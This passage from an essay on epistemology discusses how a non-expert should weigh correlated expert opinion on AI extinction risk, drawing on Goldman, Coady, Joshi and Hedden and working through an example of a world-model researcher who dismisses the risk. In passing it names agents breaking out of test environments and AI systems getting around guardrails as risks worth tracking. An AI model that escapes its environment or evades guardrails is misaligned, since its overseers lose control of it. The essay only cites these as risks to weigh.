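| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number can never rise above 1/*r*, however many experts there are, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges. This is because averaging removes the mistakes that differ from person to person but leaves the ones they share (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026). *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) described the value of one more correlated expert as "usually very little".

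The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Here *r* compares the errors of two people across many questions, whereas the correlations from the surveys compare answers to two questions across many people. Estimating *r* would require a long list of forecasts with known outcomes, which will never exist for human extinction. Assuming that every pair of experts is equally correlated is also a simplification, since two students of the same professor probably share more mistakes than two strangers.

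Asking experts from several unconnected communities yields more independent opinions than asking the same number from one. If 100 experts come from two communities of 50, with a correlation of 0.3 within each community and none between them, they count as about 6.4 independent opinions, almost twice as many as 100 experts from one community. Five experts from five unconnected communities would count as five. Adding a 101st expert to a single community of 100 would add less than a thousandth of an independent opinion.

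The formula applies to averages. *The Phases of Hierarchy* warns that it doesn't determine how well a majority vote will do, which depends on how the voters influence one another. Correcting for *r* is therefore not enough when interpreting headlines about what "most researchers" think.

### When a second expert adds nothing

Goldman asks how a novice, someone who can't judge the technical evidence, could reasonably trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

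He is wary of counting heads. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement gives a novice no extra reason to trust him. More generally, when expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees, Y's agreement adds weight according to the ratio

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

A blind follower always agrees with X, so both probabilities are 1 and their ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees with X only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

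If a reader is undecided about a claim, and expert X is twice as likely to believe it when it is true as when it is false, learning that X believes it should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 67%. If a second person, Y, agrees only because X does, confidence should stay at 67%. If Y checks X's reasoning, and agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, Y's agreement should raise it to 75%. If Y were as reliable as X and judged the claim independently, it would rise to 80%. Y can therefore learn the argument from X and still add evidence by looking for mistakes that X could have missed.

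Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general. It can fail, for example, when followers choose their leader well. If a thousand competent people each compared several experts and all decided to follow the same one, their choice is evidence about that expert, even if they now repeat everything the expert says. The same would be true of students who picked a supervisor because of the supervisor's record, but not of students who picked the nearest university.

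The philosopher Zach Barnett offers a test that is easier to use. If a reader could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one person's belief. A reader should expect five employees of a world-model startup to say that world models are the path to AGI. The reader learns more when an engineer at a company that sells language models says so.

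Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anyone can check. Few people can calculate when the next eclipse will be visible from their city, but everyone there can see whether it happens. Similarly, in 2025 an outsider couldn't tell who was right about whether language models would solve famous mathematical problems, but by the end of 2026 anybody could. Those results test only what people said about mathematics, though, and a forecast of extinction couldn't be checked in time to be useful. Nearer events would make better tests, such as whether a safeguard holds when outsiders attack it or how often agents break out of their test environments.

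### Packages of views

Joshi is concerned with people who hold the whole set of views typical of one side. In American politics, a person's opinion on gun control helps predict their opinion on the minimum wage, although neither opinion commits them to the other. If one side is right about all such questions, the other must be wrong about all of them, which is odd because ignorance would explain only random mistakes. When members of the public take a difficult physics exam, for example, their wrong answers are scattered and don't converge on a second complete set. Joshi thinks it more likely that people on both sides got their views from something other than the evidence, so anyone who holds a whole set should become less confident in it.

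Joshi partly anticipates a good reply, which is that views resting on a single fact can all be right or wrong together. An engineer who uses the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get a whole series of calculations wrong, while one who uses the right figure can get them all right. Joshi accepts that the special problem disappears if a single principle lies behind all the disputed positions. He adds that five separate principles behind nine positions would only move the problem, because somebody would still have to explain why one side is wrong about all five.

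A sound method can also produce a package of views, even on unrelated questions. In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden imagines a large population in which some people think independently and are right 60% of the time on each of ten unrelated questions. Only about 0.6% of them will get all ten right, but that is still the most common set of answers, because any particular set with one mistake has a frequency of about 0.4%. The independent thinkers therefore form a cluster around the truth. Other clusters consist of people who copied a leader. In this model, learning that you belong to a cluster should make you more confident that you are right on all ten questions.

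Hedden's result is less useful for a specific dispute. If there are two clusters and nothing shows which one copied its leader, a person should be about 50% confident in either side of any question that divides them. Direct evidence about the question can change that. The shape of the clusters might too, because a cluster of independent thinkers should include many people who differ on one or two points, while followers should be nearly identical (Hedden admits that this difference depends on the details of his model). The model also assumes that people do better than chance on every question, which is plausible for many technical questions about AI, but nobody has shown it for the probability of extinction.

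Joshi's argument applies less strongly to AI researchers as a group than to American voters, because most researchers don't hold the packages of views that make public debates so predictable. In a survey of 406 people that Joshi cites, the correlation in absolute value was 0.39 between views on immigration and guns, and 0.44 between views on the minimum wage and policing. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, no correlation between a technical belief and a stance could have been larger than 0.28.

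LeCun's views on language models, AI takeover and openness rest mostly on separate arguments, and so do Amodei's on scaling, control and misuse. If three independent claims each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 34%. That is a reason to accept or reject each man's claims one at a time, though it doesn't suggest that either of them reasoned badly.

### A world-model researcher dismisses extinction

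A respected researcher who builds world models might tell an interviewer that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, that fears of extinction are therefore science fiction, and that governments should leave AI developers alone. This familiar combination contains a claim about language models, a claim about future systems and a conclusion about policy.

The researcher is an expert on language models who knows how neural networks learn and where current systems fail, and who can give reasons that other specialists can check. The reader can ask what the researcher predicted before 2026, including whether they expected language models to fail at mathematics. However, the researcher probably hasn't seen the leading laboratories' unreleased models, and their company will be worth more if language models disappoint. Agreement from the researcher's own colleagues adds little support,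 so agreement from someone at a rival laboratory counts for more.

The claim about future systems doesn't follow. Before the interview, the reader might have given language models a 50% chance of leading to AGI by some date and other methods a 20% chance of getting there first, with a 10% chance of catastrophe in either case. The total risk is 7%. If the researcher completely convinces the reader that language models are a dead end, the first chance falls to zero. The second might rise to 30%, because other methods no longer have to arrive before language models do. The risk is now 3%, which is still far too high to call science fiction. To bring it down to 0.1%, the reader would also have to lower the chance that AGI built by other methods causes a catastrophe from 10% to about 0.3%, and the case against language models gives no reason to do that.

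The researcher may also have something useful to say about that number. Someone who builds planners knows more than most people about whether one can be made to obey a guardrail. But specialists in safety and computer security are also needed to judge whether people can specify the right guardrails, whether the system could find a way around them and whether a criminal could remove them. Goldman distinguishes between knowing a field's main truths and knowing the evidence and arguments about them. Nobody has yet built an AGI, so on the danger it would pose, experts can demonstrate the second kind of expertise much more easily than the first. One way to check for it is to ask the researcher to explain the best argument for the opposite view. The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study could do this, and someone who can't probably hasn't considered the question for long.

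The policy conclusion depends on more than the risk estimate. A 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight million expected deaths, so even a reader who accepts the researcher's optimism might want precautions if they imposed little burden. Other readers might accept a higher risk to get new medicines, or might care more about fraud and hacking than about extinction. The researcher can say which rules would obstruct their work, and economists, lawyers and security specialists can estimate the rules' other effects. How much risk to accept is partly a question of values, on which a researcher has no more authority than anyone else.

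So the reader could reasonably give a lot of weight to the researcher's view of language models, a little to their view of future AI and almost none to their view on policy. The same applies to a believer in scaling who warns of extinction and asks for a licensing law. Years of correct forecasts about how fast language models would improve are good evidence that the models will keep improving, but weak evidence about whether people could control the result.
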